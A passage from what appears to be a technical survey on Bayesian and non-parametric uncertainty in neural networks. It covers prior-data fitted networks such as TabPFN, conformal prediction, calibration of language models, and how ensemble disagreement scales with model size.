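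Another approach lets depth grow with width. Aitchison found that the variance of the prior kernel is roughly proportional to the number of layers divided by the width, so it does not vanish if depth and width grow together. In a deep linear network, each layer multiplies the prior variance at an input by a random factor close to 1, and these factors accumulate. With one layer for every ten units of width, the resulting variance lies between about 0.38 and 2.2 in 95% of random networks. With as many layers as units of width, the range is about 0.02 to 5.9. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica showed in 2019 that the NTK of a ReLU network also stays random in this limit and changes during training.

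This limit has an advantage over deep kernel machines for error bars, because its prior still covers many kernels and a finite dataset can leave some doubt about which is right. But predictions then require averaging over the possible kernels, so a single matrix calculation is no longer enough. Practical networks may also be too wide for uncertainty about the kernel to matter much.

Noisy training links maximal-update scaling to Bayes' rule. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) derives the kernel of an infinitely wide feature-learning network after Langevin dynamics has converged to the posterior. Regression with this kernel closely matched the predictions of finite networks trained with Langevin dynamics. This result does not establish how well the posterior's spread matches real errors.

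Computation limits how far anyone can test these theories. According to Milsom and colleagues, most theories of feature learning could not be applied to common datasets in 2023, and one of the more practical ones had been applied to only 2,048 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

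## Networks trained to output Bayesian predictions

A Gaussian process has an exact formula for its posterior because its prior is simple. Richer priors, such as a mixture of many kinds of neural network, usually have no such formula, but a computer can draw functions from them. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) used such draws to train a neural network that takes a whole dataset as input and outputs the posterior predictive distribution. They called it a prior-data fitted network (PFN).

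### Training on simulated datasets

Training repeats four steps, typically for millions of datasets:

1. Draw a function from the prior.
2. Choose random inputs and simulate noisy outputs for them, which gives a small dataset.
3. Hide some of the outputs.
4. Give the network the visible rows and the inputs of the hidden ones, and adjust its weights to reduce −log q, where q is the probability it assigned to each hidden output.

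A user gives the trained network a real dataset and some new inputs, and it returns its predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and uses attention to relate the rows of the dataset to one another. For numerical outputs, it assigns a probability to each of many small intervals, so the predictive distribution can be skewed or have several peaks.

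A coin example shows why this training leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose half of all coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The computer draws a coin, tosses it twice, gives the network the first result and asks for the second. When the first toss is heads, the second is also heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A network that gives heads a probability q in this situation has an average loss of

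−0.82 log q − 0.18 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Seeing heads raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 90%, and averaging 0.9 and 0.1 with these weights gives 0.82. The network can learn this number without ever representing a posterior over coins.

The general proof is almost as short. Let p be the posterior predictive distribution for a new input x given a dataset D, and q the network's prediction. Averaged over the simulated data, the loss is

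E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[entropy of p] + E[KL(p, q)]

The first term does not depend on the network. The second is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training therefore moves the network towards the posterior predictive distribution of whatever prior generated the data.

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on GPs with fixed kernel settings, whose exact predictions can be computed. The PFN's means and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and its predictions stayed close to optimal with up to 2,000 data points. They then put a prior on the kernel settings, which rules out an exact formula. The PFN predicted simulated data better than the two usual approximations. It was more than 200 times as fast as picking the most probable settings and at least 1,000 times as fast as Monte Carlo sampling.

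Bayesian optimisation benefits from this speed because it computes a new posterior after every trial. *α-PFN* (2026) trains one PFN on simulated GP functions and a second to predict how much a proposed trial would reveal about the optimum. The method was competitive with existing approximations and, in some cases, more than 50 times faster.

### In what sense a PFN is non-parametric

A PFN's prior can be a GP, a mixture of networks or any other process that a computer can simulate, so the functions drawn from it need not have a fixed number of parameters. Like a GP, the PFN uses the full training data at prediction time instead of first reducing the data to fitted weights. With more rows of training data, the same PFN can produce a more detailed function.

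A PFN is a finite network, however, so it can represent only some of the possible rules for turning datasets into predictions. Its training also covers datasets only up to a certain size. The GP formulas hold for any number of observations, whereas a PFN approximates the right answer for datasets that resemble the simulated ones it was trained on.

### From a thousand rows to a million

The most widely used PFNs make predictions from tables, in which each row might be a patient and each column a measurement. The first, TabPFN, appeared in 2022, and Prior Labs, a company founded by Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and Sauraj Gambhir, now develops it. According to the company's *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version was the first model of this kind to outperform tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the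 errors of the earlier ones, had been the default method for tables for decades.

| Release | Date | Rows | Columns | Weights in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

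No single kernel suits every table, so these models use a very broad prior. To simulate a table, the computer draws a random diagram of causes and effects and assigns random functions, such as small neural networks or decision trees, to its links. It then passes noise through the diagram. Some of the resulting variables become the input columns, and another becomes the output to predict.

Reaching a million rows required a different architecture. TabPFN v2 keeps a separate representation for each cell or small group of cells, so its computation grows with the number of columns times the square of the number of rows. TabICL, an open family of models by Jingang Qu and colleagues, first compresses each row into a single vector, and TabPFN-3 adopted this design. TabPFN-3 summarises each column with 128 inducing points, which serve a similar purpose to those in an approximate GP. It then merges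 the columns of each row and relates the rows to one another. By default, it averages its predictions over eight rearranged versions of the table. For a million rows, each version needs about 7 gigabytes of stored results, compared with 8 terabytes for the covariance matrix of an exact GP. For large tables, computation still grows with the square of the number of rows.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) compares these models with tuned alternatives on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess:

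| Method | Elo | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 seconds |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 seconds |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM (trees), tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 417 seconds |
| CatBoost (trees), tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 1,346 seconds |
| XGBoost (trees), tuned and ensembled | 1352 | 693 seconds |

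On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 462 points over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. The PFNs used their default settings.

TabPFN-3.5's lead is smaller when the test rows differ systematically from the training rows. BeyondArena includes tests on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital, and on rows from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall, but tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks did best on the grouped, temporal and very large datasets. When Prior Labs left out datasets with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best alternatives on the remaining grouped and temporal datasets.

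### Calibration on real tables

PFNs are usually well calibrated on ordinary classification tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured an average ECE of 0.043 for TabPFN and 0.042 for TabICL over 49 datasets, with accuracies of 85.4% and 86.4%. Replacing TabICL's output stage with a comparison to a typical example of each class lowered accuracy by only one percentage point but raised the ECE to 0.463. The internal features were still good enough to pick the right class, so calibration depended on how the trained output stage turned them into probabilities.

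The advantage also appears on features extracted by other pretrained networks. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) reported an ECE of 0.019 for TabICLv2 on ten-class tasks with such features, compared with 0.037 for nearest neighbours, the best classical method.

Training on simulated tables does not guarantee good calibration. *TabTune* (2025) found an ECE of 0.028 to 0.043 for TabPFN v2 on three collections of datasets, but above 0.19 for Mitra, another model trained on simulated tables. Further training made Mitra's confidence more realistic, lowering its ECE to between 0.03 and 0.05, but its predictions were still much less informative than TabPFN's, with a Brier score above 0.34 compared with about 0.15 or less.

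Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TabReliBench*, ran a broader test on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets of at most 10,000 rows. In classification, LimiX-2 was the most accurate, TabPFN-3.5 had the best Brier score and Causilo had the lowest ECE. In regression, most PFN-style models had narrow 90% intervals that contained close to 90% of the true values. XGBoost's intervals were the widest but contained far fewer than 90% of the true values.

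Zhao and colleagues also searched for a slice of the input space where coverage was poor and measured coverage there on held-out data. Coverage in the slice was lower than overall coverage for every model, although the gap was small for TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo. Good predictions did not reliably indicate good calibration in regression, and general properties of a dataset, such as its size or missing values, were weak predictors of coverage errors.

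### Prior, context and amortisation error

Even a perfectly calibrated PFN may differ from the Bayesian answer it is supposed to give. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a PFN on real tasks into three kinds. Context error comes from having a finite dataset, and exact Bayesian inference has it too. Amortisation error is the KL divergence between the network's prediction and the exact posterior predictive distribution, averaged over the prior. (Amortising inference means doing most of the computation once, in advance.) Prior error arises when real tasks differ from the simulated ones.

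In the coin example, someone who knew which coin was in use would have an average log loss of 0.325. The exact Bayesian prediction after one toss has a loss of 0.471, so the context error is 0.146. A network that predicts 80% instead of 82% adds an amortisation error of about 0.001.

The full decomposition splits the prior error into three parts. If λ is the share of real tasks that the prior can generate, the loss in excess of someone who knows the true probabilities is

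coverage + λ (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

Coverage is the distance from the real tasks to the closest tasks the prior can generate. Transport is positive if real tasks are concentrated where the network does badly. When the prior cannot generate the real task, the off-support term compares the network with the closest task the prior can generate. This term can be negative.

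Suppose every real coin is fair, so λ is zero. The closest coin in the prior gives one side 90%, for a coverage error of 0.511. After one toss, the exact Bayesian prediction averages over the two kinds of coin, which makes the off-support term −0.247 and the total excess loss 0.263. More data makes the prediction worse. After 100 tosses the numbers of heads and tails are rarely equal, and if only biased coins are allowed, even a small imbalance is strong evidence for one kind over the other. In 92% of cases the model gives one side a probability of 89% or more, and its average excess loss rises to about 0.46. A PFN that reproduced Bayes' rule exactly would make the same mistake. The priors behind TabPFN and TabICL are far broader, but the guarantee that error bars are right on average over the prior does not extend to tables outside it.

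Measuring the amortisation error requires a close approximation to the exact answer, which is infeasible to compute for these broad priors. Hülskamp and colleagues therefore kept TabICL's realistic generator for the input columns but produced the labels with a small random neural network, whose posterior they could sample. Each of the 512 test tasks had four inputs and a yes-or-no label. They ran 24 Monte Carlo chains of 60,000 steps for every task, and adding chains beyond about 12 hardly changed the results. In earlier, similar comparisons by Müller and colleagues, the PFN had done better than the sampling method meant to serve as a reference.

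The new reference had a slightly lower average log loss than the PFN for datasets of 4 to 4,096 rows. With 1,024 rows or more, a tenth of the inputs, mostly near the boundary between the two classes, accounted for over 80% of the remaining error. With 4,096 rows, the PFN's probability was outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs.

Despite these differences, the PFN was well calibrated on average once it had at least 64 rows. Many different predictors can be calibrated, so calibration cannot show that a network has computed the right posterior. The gap also grew when Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied the test features by 1.5 to 3, which made them unusual under the training distribution. The labels still came from the same family of functions, so exact Bayesian inference would have handled the change without difficulty.

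### Disagreement between trained networks

Hülskamp and colleagues tested whether enough training on simulated data, which are unlimited, would remove all the amortisation error. They trained several networks from different random starts on separate simulated datasets. As they added more data, the part of the error due to limited training data fell 30- to 50-fold, roughly as theory predicts.

Disagreement between the networks fell much less. As the number of simulated datasets grew beyond about 10,000, the share of real test rows on which two TabICLv2 networks chose different classes fell from 9.1% to 7.6%. For nanoTabPFN, a simplified version of TabPFN, it fell further, from 6.7% to 3.7%. Making the TabICLv2 networks six times larger reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. The networks probably disagree mostly about inputs that are rare under the prior, because these contribute little to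 the training loss.

Averaging the networks' predictions removes part of this error. The logarithm is concave, so the log loss of the averaged probabilities is never higher than the networks' average log loss. For example, if two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to the outcome that occurs, their average loss is 0.231, while the averaged prediction of 0.8 has a loss of 0.223.

On 30 real classification datasets, deep ensembles improved the log score by 1.7% to 3.1% with 1,000 rows, a size within the training range, and by 1.8% to 2.8% with 10,000 rows. Using Monte Carlo to sample many nearby settings of the weights added at most 0.42%. Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight full-size TabICLv2 classifiers for 27.5% of the usual number of steps each. Together they reached an Elo of 1552 on TabArena, close to the official model's 1575. Because the eight networks can train in parallel,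 training them took 0.37 times as long as the official training, although it required about 2.2 times as many steps in total.

Unlike epistemic uncertainty in a GP, the spread of such an ensemble measures only how much the predictions depend on the training run. In the coin example, perfectly trained PFNs would all predict 82% after one toss, even though there would still be a 10% chance that the coin favours tails, because each network's prediction already includes uncertainty about the coin. The spread also misses errors that all the networks share. Zhao and colleagues found that ensembling improved the predictions of PFN-style models but did not consistently improve their calibration.

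### No guarantee that more data will help

Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, pointed out that the convergence results for Bayesian models with suitable priors do not carry over to a PFN. The first TabPFN trained on datasets of 1 to 1,023 rows, and that training does not determine its behaviour on 5,000 rows. Its predictions still kept improving on larger datasets, which needed a separate explanation.

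Nagler treated the trained network as a fixed rule and separated its error into variance and bias. The variance vanishes as the dataset grows if changing one of its n rows never moves the prediction by more than a constant times n^(−a), for some a above 1/2. The bias vanishes only if the rule also comes to rely on rows close to the new input.

Suppose a rule predicts the wear on a machine part at 20 degrees by averaging all measurements between 10 and 30 degrees. With more measurements, this average varies less between datasets, but it may still differ from the wear at 20 degrees. To remove this bias, the rule has to narrow its window as data accumulate. Nagler showed that the transformers used in PFNs ensure that the variance vanishes but not that predictions become more local in this way, and that a simple added step to localise TabPFN's predictions reduced their bias. Without localisation,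 predictions may stop varying between datasets while remaining wrong, which could make error bars misleading.

Newer models adjust their attention according to the number of rows, which helps on large tables but does not prove convergence in general. Stronger results exist for some single quantities. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) corrects a PFN's estimate of an average treatment effect, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure across a population. Under certain conditions, the variance of the corrected posterior approaches the standard value for an efficient estimator. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) bounds the worst-case squared error of a corrected estimate by a term of order 1/n plus a remainder. Neither result covers a PFN's predictions for individual rows.

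### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can correct a model's average coverage without assuming that its prior is right. In the split version, the user sets aside some labelled rows as a calibration set and gives the model the rest. The user then scores each calibration row by how badly its true output fits the model's prediction, for example by the absolute error, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration rows and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The prediction set for a new input contains every output whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

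With 99 calibration rows, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the new row comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it is at or below the cutoff at least 90% of the time. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces wide sets.

This guarantee is an average over inputs. In the earlier example, the noise standard deviation was 0.5 for half the inputs and 1.5 for the rest. Conformal prediction with absolute errors as scores and many calibration rows would widen every interval to about 2.47 either side of the mean. Overall coverage would rise from 93% to 95%, but it would be almost 100% in the quieter half and only 90% in the noisier one. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exact coverage at every input from finite data unless its intervals are uselessly wide.

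Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to reduce this unevenness with a better score. The score for each possible output is the total probability that the PFN assigns to all outputs that are at least as likely under its predictions. This score adapts to noise levels that the PFN's predictions capture, and the prediction set can consist of separate pieces when the distribution has two peaks. In one test on simulated data, TabPFN-3's regions had to hold 96.8% of its predicted probability to contain the true output 95% of the time.

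The correction needs labelled data that the PFN could otherwise use. Park and colleagues compared a PFN given all 1,536 labelled rows with one given 512, leaving 1,024 for calibration. Holding out rows for calibration brought overall coverage closer to 95% for both TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. It also reduced the average coverage error at individual inputs across nine simulated problems, and within groups of similar rows in most comparisons on real data. The cutoff is estimated from the calibration rows, so coverage varies more when there are fewer of them. In the ideal case, with a 95% target, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,024 rows and 2.7 for 50.

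Zhao and colleagues found that conformal correction did little for PFN-style models on the much larger collection in *TabReliBench*, because most already had nearly the right overall coverage. It did not reliably close the gaps between subgroups. The standard guarantee also doesn't apply when new rows come from a different source. If the calibration rows come from one hospital and the new patients from another, their scores may follow different distributions, and the cutoff that gave 90% coverage at the first hospital may give much less at the second.

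## Calibration of large finite networks and ensembles

PFNs are finite networks that approach Bayesian predictions because their training minimises log loss on simulated data. Language models minimise the same loss on real text, without an explicit prior or a posterior over their weights. Infinite models may be unnecessary if this training gives reliable probabilities and users can train an ensemble where they need more reliability. Pretraining does produce good calibration on average, but disagreement within an ensemble reveals only a small part of the remaining error.

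### Overconfident classifiers and deep ensembles

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that the deep image classifiers of the time were often far more confident than accurate. After a large network has learned to classify every training image correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, so training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 100%.

One recommended calibration method is temperature scaling, which divides the network's logits by a constant T chosen on held-out data. With two classes, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

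In temperature scaling, a constant that suits ordinary images may not suit corrupted ones. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2017, and in 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared them with temperature scaling and several approximate Bayesian methods on shifted data. Ensembles did best overall, and their lead over temperature scaling grew as the shift became more severe. In later work, the convolutional NNGP was better calibrated than these ensembles on the worst corruptions of CIFAR-10, but much less accurate on ordinary images.

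Bayesian neural networks did not clearly improve on ensembles. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that these networks predicted better with a "cold" posterior, which is the posterior density raised to a power greater than one. This concentrates the posterior on fewer settings of the weights. For a Gaussian posterior, a power of four halves the standard deviation. If the prior and the noise model were right, this sharpening should make predictions worse on average.

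Aitchison replied that the noise model was wrong because image datasets keep mostly examples on which human labellers agree, so the labels are more reliable than the model assumes. In 2021, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues sampled posteriors much more thoroughly and found that sharpening was mostly unnecessary when the training data did not include altered copies of the images. Their Bayesian networks beat ordinarily trained networks on normal test data but did worse than ensembles on corrupted images.

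Choosing a prior remains difficult. As *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* points out, nobody can interpret the effect of a single weight, so there is little basis for an informative prior on it. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that the field should still invest in Bayesian deep learning. In their view, the emphasis on accuracy with large image and language datasets neglects uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data. They proposed combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models.

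### Why log loss tends to produce calibration

Language models pretrained to predict the next token in a large collection of text usually give well-calibrated probabilities. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tried to correct the probabilities of 45 open pretrained models on recent web text. No correction lowered the log loss by more than 0.34%. The ECE, which they reported for 23 of the models, was between 0.004 and 0.016. These tests cannot prove that the probabilities are fully calibrated, because a different correction might reveal more miscalibration.

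Calibration on single tokens is weak evidence of calibration on whole answers, because different token sequences, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", can express the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence in that group's answer.

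They proved that this confidence is calibrated exactly when a certain kind of adjustment cannot lower the log loss. Take all the questions on which the model's confidence is c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Multiply the probability of every wording of the favoured answer by e^τ, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The average loss changes by

log(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a. If confidence exceeds accuracy, a slightly negative τ lowers the loss, and if the two are equal, no τ lowers it. With 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best τ is −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 per question.

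The rest of the argument is a conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make this adjustment it must be able to estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. They therefore predict good calibration for pretrained models that answer directly, and make no such prediction for models with other kinds of training or for answers that follow a long chain of reasoning.

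More than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely supported this. Nearly all the pretrained models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions the add-ons predicted best were also the best calibrated.

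### After further training and on unfamiliar tasks

Developers usually train a language model further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people prefer or that a checker marks as correct. This training does not necessarily reward calibrated probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the first answer with probability q earns an average reward of 0.4 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, where the model has 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

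Nakkiran and colleagues found that many of the models they tested with this further training were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. They also compared three versions of one seven-billion-parameter model. Two of them, the pretrained version and one trained further on example answers, were trained to minimise log loss. The third also went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, and it was less well calibrated than the other two.

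Reasoning before answering also made models miscalibrated, sometimes underconfident rather than overconfident. On school mathematics problems, a pretrained model's most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the alternatives.

Many users see only the confidence a model states in words, which can be much less informative. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven instruction-trained models for an answer and a confidence score. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. On both question sets, every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which barely changed with size.

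Temperature scaling cannot fix the worst of these cases. A positive T never moves a confidence from above 50% to below 50%, so a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time stays overconfident. One model was right on 22.4% of questions designed to exploit common misconceptions. Temperature scaling left it with an ECE of 0.283, close to the 0.276 that is the theoretical minimum for this method. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant, reduced the ECE to 0.060. The best T also depended on the task. For one seven-billion-parameter model, it was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on the misconception questions.

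Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to state how likely its answer was to be wrong. One version earned a reward based on the Brier score. For the other, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used Platt scaling to convert this spread into a probability of error. The reward depended on how closely the stated uncertainty matched that probability. Both versions trained on trivia questions, and the mathematics problems were new to them:

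| Method | ECE, trivia | ECE, mathematics | Ranking of errors, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.420 | 0.322 | 54% |
| Reasoning before stating uncertainty | 0.342 | 0.223 | 62% |
| Reward based on the Brier score | 0.157 | 0.333 | 67% |
| Reward based on the spread of answers | 0.072 | 0.032 | 67% |

The last column gives the chance that a wrong answer is given higher uncertainty than a right one, so random guessing would score 50%. The two trained versions ranked errors equally well on mathematics, but the Brier-trained version's probabilities were miscalibrated. A proper score rewards calibration only on the questions used in training. The results for the other reward are promising but come from one model and one unfamiliar task.

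Calibration can also come from recognising which questions are generally hard, without tracking what a particular model has learned. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using saved versions of the same model from different stages of training. They chose questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly, so question difficulty could not explain the difference.

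On the full set of quiz questions, the confidence of one eight-billion-parameter model separated right from wrong answers almost as well as a method trained on the versions under test (0.886 versus 0.890). On the selected questions, the gap was wider (0.760 versus 0.825). The model's confidence was less closely tied to what it had learned than its good overall calibration suggested.

### Disagreement in wider networks

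Disagreement within an ensemble might help identify unfamiliar inputs on which a single model's probabilities are unreliable, but this disagreement tends to shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this an epistemic uncertainty collapse and suggests that a wide network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones.

The variance between averages of M independent networks is 1/M of the variance between individual networks, so the averages disagree less than the networks do. Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of increasing size, from single networks to two groups of twelve. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, disagreement between the groups fell as the groups grew. A user who compared only the group averages would see less uncertainty with larger groups, even though the networks had not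 changed.

Kirsch found a similar decline in disagreement as networks trained on handwritten digits became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Ten smaller networks extracted from a single wide one recovered much of the disagreement of a full ensemble. These results are consistent with the explanation, but Kirsch acknowledges that they do not prove it. The wider ensembles were also slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so disagreement was no worse at identifying unfamiliar inputs in that test, even though it was lower.

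Kirsch connects the collapse to NTK theory, arguing that infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their starting weights. This is true in the feature-learning limits, but under the standard NTK scaling, infinitely wide ensemble members still disagree away from the data.

### Error that an ensemble cannot show

A decline in disagreement is appropriate if the models' errors decline equally fast. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both disagreement and error. A language model's average log loss consists of irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and reducible loss, which a better model could remove. For a calibrated model, they identified the reducible loss with epistemic uncertainty.

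Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only some of their error. The members can agree closely and all be wrong in the same places, as happens when straight lines are fitted to data from a curve. The error that remains because no model in the chosen family matches the truth is called capacity error. Ensembles and Bayesian methods that use a single architecture cannot detect it, because the better model lies outside their prior. The theorems on misspecification describe the same problem.

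To separate the two parts, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combined the ensemble members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling. For this average,

mean reducible loss of the members = disagreement + reducible loss of the ensemble

where disagreement is the mean KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to those of its members. For example, suppose a word has a 50% chance of coming next and two models give it 80% and 70%. The ensemble gives it 75%. The members' mean reducible loss is 0.155, of which disagreement accounts for 0.007, or about 4%. The other 96% is invisible to anyone who sees only the two predictions.

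They then measured how each part changes with the number of parameters, N, in several families of open models. Most of the ensembles contained models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The Qwen ensembles instead paired models of similar size from two generations. Disagreement fell roughly as a power of N, with exponents of about 0.12 to 0.20, and the error that the ensemble missed fell faster:

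| Model family | Largest size in the fit | Exponent for disagreement | Exponent for missed error | Projected visible share at 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4 billion | 0.20 | 0.29 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen | 14.8 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 33% (17–42%) |
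| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 20% (11–25%) |

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces disagreement by 24% to 37% and the missed error by 42% to 53%. Disagreement shrinks, as Kirsch found, but it accounts for a growing share of the total error. Even so, the projections for a trillion parameters show disagreement missing most of the error, though they extend far beyond the model sizes used in the fits. The missed error also includes mistakes that the ensemble members share because of their data or training, so not all of it is capacity error.

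The visible share depends on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss any of their tested models achieved. The ranges in the table reflect only this uncertainty. If the irreducible loss were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share would fall with size instead of rising. The disagreement measurements do not depend on this estimate.

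In small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained, disagreement between training runs hardly changed once training had used more than about 25 bytes of text per parameter. This disagreement is therefore a poor substitute for posterior variance, which should fall as data accumulate.

### Cheaper ensembles and single larger models

Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so it is tempting to train one model part of the way and then continue it in several versions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on small models with up to 170 million parameters. If the versions share a fraction s of their training, the proportion of disagreement they lose is approximately

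0.857 × s^0.445

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement but saves only a quarter of the computation for a pair of models. Branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. The formula comes from one shared starting run at each size, so it is less certain than it appears from the fit.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires even fewer resources because it freezes the shared model and trains only a small set of added weights. Pairs of models trained this way disagreed two to four times less than pairs that branched at the same point but had all their weights trained. Methods that approximate the posterior around a single trained network probably also produce too little disagreement, because they explore only solutions close to that network.

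Rewarding the models for disagreeing did not help much. In late-branching pairs, a strong reward raised disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the models' individual predictions got worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit.

In most of the comparisons, a single larger model had a lower loss than an ensemble that used the same resources. The gap narrowed with size, and the fitted laws predict that ensembles will eventually have the lower loss. With the same data and total number of parameters, the predicted crossover for a pair of Pythia models is between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model. For DataDecide models with equal training computation, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion.

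Ensembles did better on specialised text such as chess games, folk tunes and formal proofs. Their members could disagree several times more on this text than on web text, and many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget.

### Unbounded models or growing ones

Neal objected to limiting a network's size because a small network probably cannot represent the true relationship. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results add to his argument for infinite networks by showing that an ensemble of limited networks cannot measure the resulting capacity error. A non-parametric model with a broad enough prior can approximate the true relationship arbitrarily well, so its posterior can in principle include the uncertainty that a fixed family leaves out. Whether it does in practice depends on the prior. A GP with too smooth a prior can approximate almost any function and still have error bars that are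 far too narrow.

A developer can instead keep every network finite and make it larger as the data grow. A common formula for a language model's loss, with N parameters and D training tokens, is

E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where E is the irreducible loss and a and b are constants. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D. When α and β are equal, the lowest loss for a given amount of computation comes from increasing N and D in the same proportion, so twice as much data calls for a model twice as large. No model in this sequence is infinite, but there is no fixed limit on capacity either. Computation now determines the size, whereas the researchers Neal disagreed with had chosen small networks to avoid overfitting.

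This approach has worked extremely well for prediction, and it reduces capacity error without a prior over functions, but slowly. With the exponents in the table, halving the missed error requires a model about 8 to 18 times as large. Making the model larger also doesn't show where the current one is wrong.

A model's error can be estimated by comparing the model with a much stronger one. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used stronger models as stand-ins for the truth and tested which signals predicted smaller models' errors at particular points in a text. At the largest sizes in the four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% to 27% for the uncertainty in a single model's own prediction. Disagreement can therefore help locate errors, even though it greatly understates their size. The part of the error it misses can't be estimated this way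 for the strongest available model, because there is no better model to compare it with.
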